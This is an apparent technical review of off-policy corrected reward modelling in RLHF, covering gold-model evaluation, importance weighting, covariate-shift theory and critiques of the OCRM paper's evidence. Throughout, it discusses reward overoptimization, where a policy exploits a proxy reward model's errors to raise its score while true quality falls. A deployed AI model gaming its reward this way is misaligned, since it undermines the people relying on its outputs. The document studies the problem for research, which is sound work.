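# Do reweighted reward models agree better with the gold reward? The measured effects of off-policy correction

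## What is being corrected, and how is agreement with the gold reward measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model to give answers that people prefer when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Annotators compare pairs of the model's responses. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The comparisons come from an early version of the language model, so the reward model may be wrong about the noticeably different text that the language model writes by the end of training.

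Off-policy correction is one proposed repair. It retrains the reward model on the old labelled pairs, giving more weight to those the language model is now more likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) turns this idea into a training method, OCRM, and provides most of the direct evidence about it. No human judged the results. In nearly all the experiments, a large, fixed "gold" reward model labels the pairs and later grades the trained language model. A claim that correction works is therefore a claim about gold reward, and its reliability depends on how that reward is measured.

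### From comparisons to a reward

The pipeline follows *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained language model to imitate example answers, in this case the short summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts. The resulting model is called the SFT policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, and here it means the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

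Next, the SFT policy generates two responses to each prompt and an annotator picks the better one. (Stiennon and colleagues mixed in summaries from other sources, among them the human-written ones. Ackermann and colleagues draw both responses from the SFT policy, and their correction needs to know that policy, because it divides by the probability that the SFT policy gave to each response.)

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response a₁ to response a₀ at σ(R(a₁) − R(a₀)), where R is an unobserved score for each response and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the reward model then means minimizing, on average over the pairs,

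−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)).

This loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points below. The fitted model is called the proxy reward model because it stands in for the judgement that produced the labels.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization) shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. Developers usually subtract the penalty β · log[π_now(response)/π_SFT(response)] from the reward, where π_now is the current policy. The average of that logarithm over the current policy's responses is the KL divergence from the SFT policy, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. It is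 zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different.

### Why the policy leaves the data behind

The last stage causes drift because every update makes high-scoring responses more common. After enough updates, the policy mostly writes text that was rare among the labelled pairs. The proxy's scores for such text are extrapolations. Some will be too high, and the updates favour the responses that receive them. The KL penalty is partly meant to limit this drift. Stiennon and colleagues explain that it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from the reward model's training data.

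To see what happens when the penalty is weak, they also trained policies against one reward model with different values of β and had labellers compare the summaries with the human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions until the two were negatively correlated. This is called overoptimization, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. Agreement with labellers also fell for ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts overlapping words, from about 57% on pairs from the supervised models to about 50%, the level of chance, on pairs from the models trained with human feedback.

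The view that drift is the cause is now fairly common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states in its background section that the problem worsens as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, but it cites the OCRM paper for this, so it adds no independent support.

### The weight on a pair

Once training has moved the policy from π_SFT to π_now, the reward model should have a low loss on pairs that π_now would write, but every labelled pair comes from π_SFT. Importance weighting estimates the average loss on π_now's pairs from the labelled ones by multiplying each labelled pair's loss by its probability under π_now divided by its probability under π_SFT, then averaging the results.

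An example here consists of a prompt s, a chosen response a_w (the winner) and a rejected response a_l (the loser). Its probability under a policy π has four factors:

P(s) · π(a_w | s) · π(a_l | s) · P(a_w preferred to a_l | s).

The prompt comes up, the policy writes each response independently, and the annotator prefers a_w. Writing the same product for π_now and for π_SFT and dividing one by the other leaves

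w = π_now(a_w) π_now(a_l) / [π_SFT(a_w) π_SFT(a_l)],

with the prompt omitted from the notation. P(s) cancels because the prompts are the same in both cases. The labelling probability cancels because it depends on the two texts and the annotator, and not on which model wrote the texts. Someone who reads the same two summaries has the same chance of preferring the first whether an early or a late policy produced them. This is what makes the method cheap. Nobody knows the labelling probability, and nobody needs to, whereas a language model can compute the probability of any given text. The cancellation would fail if the annotators or their instructions changed between the old labels and the judgement that the policy should now satisfy.

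The weight is symmetric in the two responses, so a pair gets the same weight whether the policy has come to favour the winner or the loser by a given factor. Reweighting changes how much each existing comparison counts, but it doesn't change the labels or add new comparisons.

The formula divides by zero unless π_SFT can produce every response that π_now can. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models always meet this condition, since their softmax output layer gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. But that probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, and a dataset of a few hundred thousand pairs will not contain a response that rare.

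### Taming the weights

Raw weights are wild because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the whole response becomes 117 times more likely, and a pair of two such responses nearly 14,000 times. A handful of pairs can then dominate the training. The effective sample size puts a number on this:

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision. It equals the actual number of pairs when all the weights are equal, and falls to 1 when one pair has all the weight.

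Ackermann and colleagues use two standard methods to limit extreme weights. Both introduce some bias in exchange for stability. One raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1, called the flattening exponent. Setting η = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, while η = 0 makes them all equal, which is ordinary unweighted training. The other replaces the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of α times the old probability plus (1 − α) times the new one. The resulting relative weight cannot exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 for α = 0.9.

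Four invented pairs show the effect. The second and third columns give the factor by which each response has become more likely than it was under the SFT policy.

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Raw weight | η = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.9 and η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 4.71 | 1.002 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.999 |
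| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.999 |
| Effective sample size | | | 1.53 | 2.75 | 1.93 | 4.00 |

With raw weights, the four pairs have an effective sample size of about 1.5, because pair A has most of the weight. Taking the square roots of the weights raises this to 2.75, but the training then fits a distribution between the old one and the new one.

The last column uses the values that Ackermann and colleagues chose for their main language-model experiments, which make the weights nearly equal. Under the formula, no pair can count for more than about 1.002 times as much as a pair whose probability has not changed, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still counts for about 0.9 times as much. The paper describes an exponent of 0.001, used without the mixture, as approximately the geometric mean of the token-by-token probability ratios for chatbot responses of 106 tokens.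 But a geometric mean over 106 tokens corresponds to an exponent of about 0.009, or 0.005 if it runs over both responses, so the value in use is five to nine times smaller. Because the weights are so close to equal, it is essential to include a fresh reward model trained on the same pairs without weights as a control.

### The gold-model setup

Measuring overoptimization with people is expensive because every point on the curve needs new labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold model compared pairs of responses from the policy and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized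 against a proxy and tracked the gold score as well. They made the proxies smaller than the gold model to imitate a reward model that is too small to capture human judgement in full.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, here with PPO and, in most runs, no KL penalty. In both cases they plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n the divergence has a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. With a and b for the fitted constants, to keep them apart from the α and β above, the curves are

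best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d).

Both curves start at zero by definition, rise, and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence, so its decline is more drawn out. It also has infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold there. They chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000, so the form was a prediction for the larger values of n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning form to GPT-4 win rates for methods that train no separate reward model, with half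 the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues attribute the constant b, which pulls the curve down, mostly to the proxy's failures on text outside its training distribution. They found that b shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger, while for reinforcement learning the constant a hardly depended on proxy size. If their interpretation is right, a successful off-policy correction for drift should reduce the later decline in the curve without changing the early part.

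Later groups rebuilt the setup with open models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. OCRM's gold model is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has 8 billion parameters. It labelled 278,496 pairs per task, again always in favour of the higher score. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) kept this gold model for their follow-up on Reddit summaries in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

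The gold reward itself comes from a model. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, and that two reward models may share errors in a way that a reward model and a person do not.

### Scores without a zero

Overoptimization can't be measured by subtracting the raw gold score from the raw proxy score when reward models are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't change if we add 5 to every score, or add 5 for one prompt and subtract 3 for another. Training therefore doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale for any prompt.

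Sample outputs in the OCRM paper show that gold scores can differ widely between prompts. The human-written summary scores −12.7 for a post about a dog that had eaten a chocolate bar and −4.88 for a post about an expensive birthday present. This difference doesn't show which summary is better, and a negative score doesn't mean that a summary is bad.

The unit is arbitrary too. Once a proxy trained on noiseless labels ranks the training pairs correctly, it can lower its loss further by stretching its scores. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy's average score was zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled the proxies against a validation set labeled with the strength of the gold model's preference for one response over the other. They could then treat the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the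 proxy. Coste and colleagues plot the two scores on separate axes, so readers can compare little beyond whether each score rises or falls.

Retraining the proxy makes the gap between proxy and gold scores harder to interpret. Suppose the policy's responses average 3 on the old proxy and −8 on the gold model, a gap of 11. If a retrained proxy gives the same responses an average of 1, the gap shrinks to 9, but the new proxy may rank every pair exactly as the old one did and simply score every response 2 points lower. OCRM retrains its reward model every 100,000 samples, so its proxy curve can jump at each retraining because of such a shift alone. Comparing scores from before and after a retraining requires recentring and rescaling both proxies on the same responses, or using a measure that does not depend on the proxy's raw scores.

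### Four measures of the outcome

Policy-sample accuracy is the closest thing to a direct test of the reward model. It is the fraction of response pairs, sampled from the current policy for the same prompt, that the proxy and the gold model rank in the same order. Guessing gives 50%, and the offset and units of either model's rewards don't affect the result. However, the test changes as the policy does. A policy late in training may write similar responses, which are hard to rank, so accuracy can fall without any change in the reward model. Accuracies from two training runs aren't directly comparable either, because the responses come from different policies; a clean comparison tests both reward models on the same responses. Accuracy also counts a misranked near-tie and a gross misjudgement as the same error, although only the gross misjudgement is likely to misdirect training.

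The 2026 follow-up uses a related measure. Ackermann and colleagues sample from the current policy, label the pairs with the gold model and compute the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on them. This loss penalizes large errors more than small ones, but it again depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling all of a proxy's scores changes its loss without changing its rankings.

Comparing gold scores at a given KL divergence means comparing policies that have moved equally far from the SFT policy. This addresses the objection that a method may look better only because its training moved the policy more or less. However, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different kinds of optimization. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress, and a policy can also change in ways that increase the divergence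 without affecting either the proxy reward or the gold reward. The warning partly applies to off-policy correction. OCRM still trains with PPO or GRPO, but it replaces the reward model midway and moves the reference point of the KL penalty to a recent copy of the policy, so two policies at 30 nats may have reached that divergence in quite different ways. Plotting gold score against KL divergence is also little help in comparing final results if one method stops at 30 nats and the other continues to 60.

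The final gold score is the average gold score when the training budget runs out, so it depends on the budget and ignores any earlier peak. Choosing the best checkpoint by gold score would require information that nobody has when the real judge is a person. An improvement of 1 point is meaningful only in comparison with other differences on the same gold model and the same prompts. The OCRM evaluation used temperature 0.01, which nearly always picks the most likely next token, whereas the labelled pairs were sampled at temperature 1.0, which follows the policy's actual probabilities. The reported scores therefore describe the policy's top answer to each prompt and could miss a deterioration in the rest of its distribution.

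Gold-judged win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold model scores the policy's response above a reference response from the dataset. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the reward scale's lack of a meaningful zero doesn't affect the comparison, and a percentage is easy to read. However, the win rate ignores margins. On the birthday-present post, the plain PPO policy lost to the reference by 3.75 points and the OCRM policy by 0.53, but each counts as one loss. The win rate also depends on how good the references are. With the same small model, Pythia 1B, the SFT policy starts at about 18% on Reddit summaries and 12.5% on chatbot answers. A win rate already close to 100% has little room to show improvement.

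Win rates can also reflect style. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for summary length, human preference for their models over the reference summaries dropped by about 5%, and length accounted for roughly a third of the gap between their largest human-feedback model and the supervised model of the same size. A gold model may also give higher scores for length or some other surface feature. Because the gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results in these experiments, it would have passed on any such bias and then rewarded it.

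## When should reweighting be expected to help at all?

Reweighting changes which of the old pairs the reward model fits best, so it matters only if the model can't fit all of them at once. Ackermann and colleagues base their case on this condition. They assume that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward. A misspecified model must make errors somewhere, and ordinary training gives little weight to errors on kinds of text that are rare in the data.

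### A reward model that has to choose its errors

To illustrate the problem, suppose the true reward of a summary x words long is x(40 − x)/100, which rises up to 20 words and then falls. The reward model can't fit this curve because it can only give a score of b·x for some slope b. The SFT policy writes pairs of summaries with 10 and 15 words 99% of the time and pairs with 25 and 30 words 1% of the time. For the current policy, these percentages are reversed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer the longer summary in 68% of the short pairs and the shorter one in 68% of the long pairs.

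With unlimited SFT pairs, the best slope is about +0.15, which favors longer responses. For the current policy's pairs, the best slope is about −0.15. On those pairs, the positive slope gives an average loss of 0.89, which is worse than guessing (0.69), while the negative slope gives 0.63. More SFT pairs would only make the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. Importance weighting counts each long pair 99 times and each short pair 1/99 times, which changes the fitted slope to −0.15.

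More generally, one reward model fits the SFT policy's pairs best and another fits the current policy's pairs best. By definition, the first can't have a lower loss than the second on the current policy's pairs. Ackermann and colleagues say that the two losses are typically equal only at the first policy update. They conclude that standard RLHF is inconsistent, meaning it may not reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

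The argument that a better reward model leads to a better policy is weaker. The paper compares the policy that maximizes the SFT-fitted reward with the policy that maximizes the reward fitted to current outputs, scoring both with the second reward model. The second policy wins by construction because it maximizes the reward used for scoring, and the comparison doesn't use the human reward. In the example, a policy that followed the corrected slope to the end would write empty summaries, with a true reward of 0 against 4 at the peak, so the correction has to be repeated as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that corrected reward models don't guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

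### When the model can fit the truth

The statistical argument goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a new distribution, but the probability of each label given its input stays the same. Here the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the annotator's choice. Shimodaira showed that, as the sample grows, the best weights are the probability ratios if the model is misspecified and all equal if it is correctly specified. For samples of moderate size, the best weights fall between these two, which is the original reason for flattening the weights.

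Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, proves that a correct model doesn't need weights. For any single input, the true label probabilities give the lowest expected log loss, because any other probabilities add a KL divergence, which is never negative. If a model can represent the true probabilities, they therefore minimize its expected loss on every pair, and so on any weighted mixture of pairs. If the model in the length example could also use x², training on either policy's pairs would lead it to the true reward, 0.4x − 0.01x². The 1% of long pairs would be sufficient, given enough data.

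*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) extends this result to finite samples. It proves that no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor if the model is well specified, the sample is large enough and some regularity conditions hold. Its error bound for the weighted version is at least as large as the unweighted bound, and the proof requires a cap on the weights. But the paper also shows that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer while the weighted fit converges to the right one.

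Whether a reward model is misspecified is partly a matter of degree. A proxy with 1 billion parameters probably can't reproduce an 8-billion-parameter gold model exactly, so it is misspecified in the strict sense. But Ge and colleagues argue that large models are often close enough to correct specification for their result to be relevant. None of these theorems quantifies how much a particular reward model loses from slight misspecification.

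*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) answered an earlier version of this objection, in which critics said that a complex enough model makes weighting unnecessary. (Sugiyama also co-wrote the OCRM paper.) It replied that too complex a model has huge variance, so practitioners need one of intermediate complexity, and choosing it by cross-validation also requires weights. Ge and colleagues cite some theoretical support for weighting flexible models, from work on kernel methods, a family of flexible regression models. In that work, unweighted training is provably suboptimal for some shifts and training with truncated weights is optimal.

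### Does the disadvantage of unweighted training persist?

Ackermann and colleagues make a second claim, that ordinary training can remain worse than weighted training however many pairs there are. Write L_SFT and L_now for the average loss on the SFT policy's and the current policy's pairs, u for the unweighted fit, and c for the best possible fit on the current policy's pairs. They bound the disadvantage of the unweighted fit by the sum of two terms:

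(a) L_now(u) − L_SFT(u)

(b) L_SFT(c) − L_now(c).

They state that both terms are positive whenever the policies differ, because of how the minimizers are defined, and that neither term vanishes with more data. They take this to show that the method helps.

But the terms don't have to be positive. The definition of a minimizer compares different reward models on the same pairs, so it doesn't determine the sign of these terms, which each compare one reward model on different pairs. If the current policy's pairs are easier to rank, (a) is negative.

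The length model with the x² term is a counterexample. With unlimited data, its u and c both equal the true reward. On the SFT policy's pairs the loss is 0.63, because the two summaries differ by only 0.75 points. If the current policy wrote pairs of summaries 20 and 40 words long, which differ by 4 points, the loss would be 0.09. Then (a) would be −0.54 and (b) would be +0.54. Whenever the two fits are the same, (a) and (b) cancel, so in that case they can't both be positive.

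The sum is never negative in the limit of unlimited data, but a positive upper bound wouldn't prove the claim, because a difference that is at most 5 may still be zero. The derivation also drops L_SFT(u) − L_SFT(c), which can be positive in a finite sample, so the bound holds reliably only in the limit.

A more direct argument can still support the claim. With unlimited pairs, the weighted fit has the same loss as c, and u becomes the best fit on the SFT policy's pairs. The difference in loss is then L_now(u) − L_now(c), which is positive exactly when the best fit on those pairs isn't also a best fit on the new ones. For the straight-line model in the first example, the difference is 0.26, half of what the paper's bound gives. For the model with the x² term, it is zero, even though the policy has moved. A lasting difference therefore depends on the model being misspecified, and policy drift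 alone doesn't produce one.

### The price of large weights

With finite data, the weighted fit has an error of its own. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by no more than

4W·ℜ(F) + W·C·√((2/N) ln(2/δ)).

N is the number of labelled pairs, and W is the largest weight a pair can have. C is the largest possible loss on a single pair, which is finite only if the rewards are bounded. For rewards between −5 and 5, C is about 10. ℜ(F) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward model's score differences could match random plus and minus signs assigned to N pairs. It is high for a model flexible enough to fit noise, and it falls to zero as N grows if the model's parameters have a bounded norm. Both terms contain W because weighting can multiply the loss on one pair by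 up to W.

The table gives the second term alone for the 278,496 pairs in the OCRM experiments, with C = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| Largest weight W | Second term of the bound | Pairs needed to bring it down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 3 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 0.5 | about 3 × 10⁷ |
| e¹⁰ | 1,100 | about 10¹⁴ |
| e⁴⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 10⁴⁰ |

A loss difference can't exceed C, so the bound is uninformative once the second term is larger than C. With this many pairs, that happens when W is above 194, whatever the value of C.

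Weights of e⁴⁰ are plausible. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the log weight averages 40 over the current policy's pairs, because each pair contains two responses, so W must be at least e⁴⁰. One of the paper's plots of gold score extends to 80 nats. The softmax layer guarantees nonzero probabilities, which makes the method consistent in principle but puts no useful limit on W.

The table relies on an upper bound, which can be far too pessimistic, so it doesn't prove on its own that raw weights fail. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) provides stronger evidence by showing that, in a fairly general setting, importance sampling needs about e^KL samples to estimate accurately, and that this many is also enough. The divergence for a pair of responses is twice that for a single response. The OCRM dataset has 278,496 pairs, and the natural logarithm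 of that number is 12.5, so the dataset is large enough for raw weights only up to about 6 nats from the SFT policy.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the inequalities behind this rule. If the sample is too small by a factor of e^t, the chance that the estimate of a positive quantity comes near its true value is at most about e^(−t/2), plus a term for the spread of the log weights. For example, raw weights average exactly 1 over the SFT distribution, but in a sample that is far too small their average is nearly always far below 1, because the sample misses the few pairs that account for most of the total weight.

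A well-specified model can handle the same drift with far fewer examples. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, a linear regression has d inputs, and the average input shifts by a distance r. If the spread of the inputs doesn't change, the unweighted error grows in proportion to r² + d, and the KL divergence is r²/2. With 80 inputs, a shift of 40 nats only doubles the error, if the sample is large enough for the theorem to apply. Importance sampling would need about e⁴⁰ examples. The regression can extrapolate because its form is right, but weighting needs relevant examples in the sample.

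Capping and flattening the weights makes W small. But in the main language-model experiments the weights are nearly equal, so the training target stays very close to the SFT distribution, and the theorem no longer guarantees a good fit on the current policy's outputs.

### Networks that fit every training pair

The misspecification argument needs a reward model that can't fit all its data, but large networks often can. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in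 their random seed. (The first figure uses a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, which removes some noise.)

The effect of reweighting also faded when BERT, a pretrained language model, was fine-tuned to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases. In the image experiments, some of the effect returned with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, but not with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

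The shape of the loss largely explains when reweighting should help. When the reward model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin z, the loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying the loss by a weight w is then the same as subtracting log w from the margin, because w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)). A weight of 256 subtracts about 5.5. A network that already ranks every pair correctly can keep widening its margins by scaling up its scores, and once the margins reach the hundreds, a shift of 5.5 hardly matters.

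Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes it to losses with exponential tails and proposes losses with heavier, polynomial tails, which respond better to weights. Recomputing the weights during training, as OCRM does between rounds, may not avoid the effect. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that a broad class of methods that reweight repeatedly gives results close to those of unweighted training when the model is overparameterized. They also showed that regularization doesn't help if it is too weak to affect training accuracy much.

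The Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic loss applied to a difference in scores, so it has the exponential tail. OCRM's labels also make perfect separation easier, because they always follow the gold score and so never contradict one another. Human annotators disagree about close calls, which makes their choices harder to fit. A large enough network can still separate noisy data by memorizing the noise. In one test, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, and the training sample was still separable.

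These results don't prove that weights are useless for reward models, because Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes rather than individual pairs and trained for a long time. A reward model that makes only a few passes through its data may stop while the weights still have an effect. How long the effect lasts also depends on the size of the weights. A raw weight of e⁴⁰ subtracts 40 points from a margin, and its effect would take much longer to fade than that of a weight of 256. The largest weight in the main OCRM experiments, about 1.002, subtracts only 0.002.

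The paper's two-dimensional demonstration uses raw weights and a reward model with four hidden units, the kind of small, misspecified model that weighting is known to help. For the language-model experiments, the paper doesn't report the reward models' training accuracy, which would show whether they still had errors to trade off.

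## Does a reweighted reward model rank the policy's own outputs more accurately?

Ackermann and colleagues claim in their abstract that importance weighting produces a more accurate reward model, which in turn produces a better policy. They measure the reward model's accuracy directly in only one experiment, a two-dimensional toy problem without text.

### The two-dimensional experiment

The toy problem has a single state, which is like having only one prompt. A response is a point (x, y) in the square that runs from −1.5 to 1.5 on each axis. The paper gives the true reward as

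|√(x² + y²) − 0.7| + sin(4πx) + sin(6πy).

It resembles the Rastrigin function, a standard optimizer test with a regular grid of bumps over a smooth bowl. Here the first sine completes 6 cycles across the square and the second completes 9, making 54 bumps.

The starting policy takes the place of the SFT policy and generates the labelled pairs. It is a Gaussian centered on the origin with a variance of 0.7 on each axis, so about 86% of its draws land inside the square. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units (17 parameters), trained for 50 passes over the pairs. PPO then trains the policy. After every 200,000 samples, OCRM retrains the reward model on the same pairs, using importance weights with no flattening or cap. The comparison run uses PPO with the first reward model throughout.

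The first reward model ranks pairs from the starting policy well. Its accuracy on the policy's samples then drops quickly as the policy changes, and the true reward improves at first and then gets worse. Ordinary PPO stagnates at this point. With OCRM, the retrained reward model is more accurate near the current policy, and PPO can use it to improve the policy further. The paper describes the policy as close to optimal after three rounds.

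Ackermann and colleagues show these results only as curves and give no accuracy values. "Close to optimal" is also hard to check, because the printed reward formula reaches about 3.3 near one corner of the square, while the marks on the plot's true-reward axis stop at 1.2. The plotted reward may be scaled differently from the formula.

The recovery in accuracy is better evidence that the weights help than the later rise in true reward. The policy is the same just before and just after a retraining, so the old and new reward models rank the same kind of pairs. Retraining without weights would use the same objective as the first reward model, so it should improve accuracy only through a luckier random start, although the paper doesn't include this control. The rise in true reward could have other causes, because the OCRM algorithm also resets the value network (PPO's estimate of the expected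 reward) and moves the reference point of the KL penalty.

Geometry suggests why accuracy and true reward fall together in this problem. Once the policy is much narrower than a bump, the proxy and the true reward are both approximately linear over the region the policy samples. If the policy spreads equally in all directions and the two rewards' gradients point θ degrees apart, the proxy ranks a fraction 1 − θ/180 of the pairs correctly, which is 75% at 45 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. PPO moves the policy up the proxy's gradient, so when accuracy is below 50%, a small step lowers the true reward.

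### Why the toy problem favors correction

The reward model has only four hidden units, too few to reproduce the surface's 54 bumps. It is therefore misspecified by design, which is the condition under which weights should matter. The value network in the same experiment has two hidden layers of 64 units and over 4,000 parameters, and a reward model of that size could have fitted the surface much better. Because the small network can't fit every training pair, 50 passes won't necessarily remove the effect of the weights the way long training did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Weighting also makes the surface easier to fit, because the network only has to approximate the general trend around the current policy instead of the whole square.

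Having only two dimensions also helps, because it keeps the raw weights from becoming extreme. The first three rows of the table use invented Gaussian policies and the paper's starting policy, and they ignore the edges of the square. The last column gives the effective sample size as a share of the dataset, for a large dataset.

| Current policy | KL divergence for a pair | Largest possible weight | Effective share of the pairs |
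|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.5, center 0.5 from the origin | 1.1 nats | 14 | 22% |
| Standard deviation 0.3, center 1.0 from the origin | 3.8 nats | 310 | 1.3% |
| Standard deviation 0.1, center 1.5 from the origin | 9.7 nats | 130,000 | 0.003% |
| Language model 20 nats from the SFT policy | 40 nats | at least 2 × 10¹⁷ | at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ % |

In the second row, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would be equivalent to about 1,300 equally weighted ones, which is plenty for 17 parameters. But even in two dimensions, the weights become hard to use if the policy narrows enough. The paper doesn't state how many labelled pairs the toy problem has, so it isn't clear how close the experiment came to that point.

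Under the settings of the main language-model experiments, even the weight of 310 would shrink to about 1.002. The toy experiment shows that raw weights can restore accuracy in a small misspecified model, but the paper doesn't report a toy run with the language-model settings.

The tiny network may also exaggerate how much accuracy reweighting can recover. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that smaller proxies become inaccurate faster during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, finds that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handle unfamiliar samples from the policy better. Neither paper tests reweighting, but both findings suggest that it would help a large reward model less than a network with four hidden units.

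### The missing measurement for language models

For its language-model experiments, the paper reports gold scores, win rates against reference responses and KL divergence, but not policy-sample accuracy. The claim that weighting makes the reward model more accurate in this setting is therefore an inference from the better policies, which also had the benefit of the resets and the new KL reference.

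Reward models become less accurate as a language model policy drifts during training. On Reddit summaries, *Mitigating Reward Hacking* finds that a fixed proxy reward model's accuracy on policy samples falls towards 50% under ordinary training but stays around 60% when the policy update is changed. Because the policy's training alone can change this accuracy, a fair test of reweighting has to compare reward models on the same responses.

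Such a test would take little extra work. When OCRM replaces its reward model, researchers could draw two responses per prompt from the current policy and have the gold model rank them. They could then measure how often the old reward model, the weighted one, and one retrained without weights agree with those rankings. With 10,000 pairs from separate prompts, the standard error of each accuracy would be at most half a percentage point. The gold model had already labelled far more pairs to create the training data.

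A standard reward-model benchmark would be a poor substitute for testing on the policy's own outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy over a particular distribution of response pairs, and points out that RLHF applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs. Benchmark accuracy can be misleading when those outputs differ greatly from the benchmark's. A reweighted reward model could lose accuracy on a benchmark while gaining it on the policy's own outputs, since weighting allows more errors on some text to reduce them on other text.

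### Would higher accuracy be enough?

If the weights do raise accuracy, the policy should improve, but how reliably is an empirical question. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied it in a synthetic setting in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Any one of the ten can serve as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 proxy-gold pairs.

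They optimized a Llama 3 8B policy against each reward model, using best-of-n in one set of experiments and PPO without a KL penalty in the other. To grade a proxy, they compared its policy with one optimized directly against the gold model under the same settings:

(gold score with the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score with the gold model − starting gold score).

A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model. Zero means that the policy did not improve on the starting policy, and a negative ratio means that it got worse. The paper uses this ratio to estimate policy regret, the performance lost by optimizing against the wrong reward. A higher ratio means less regret.

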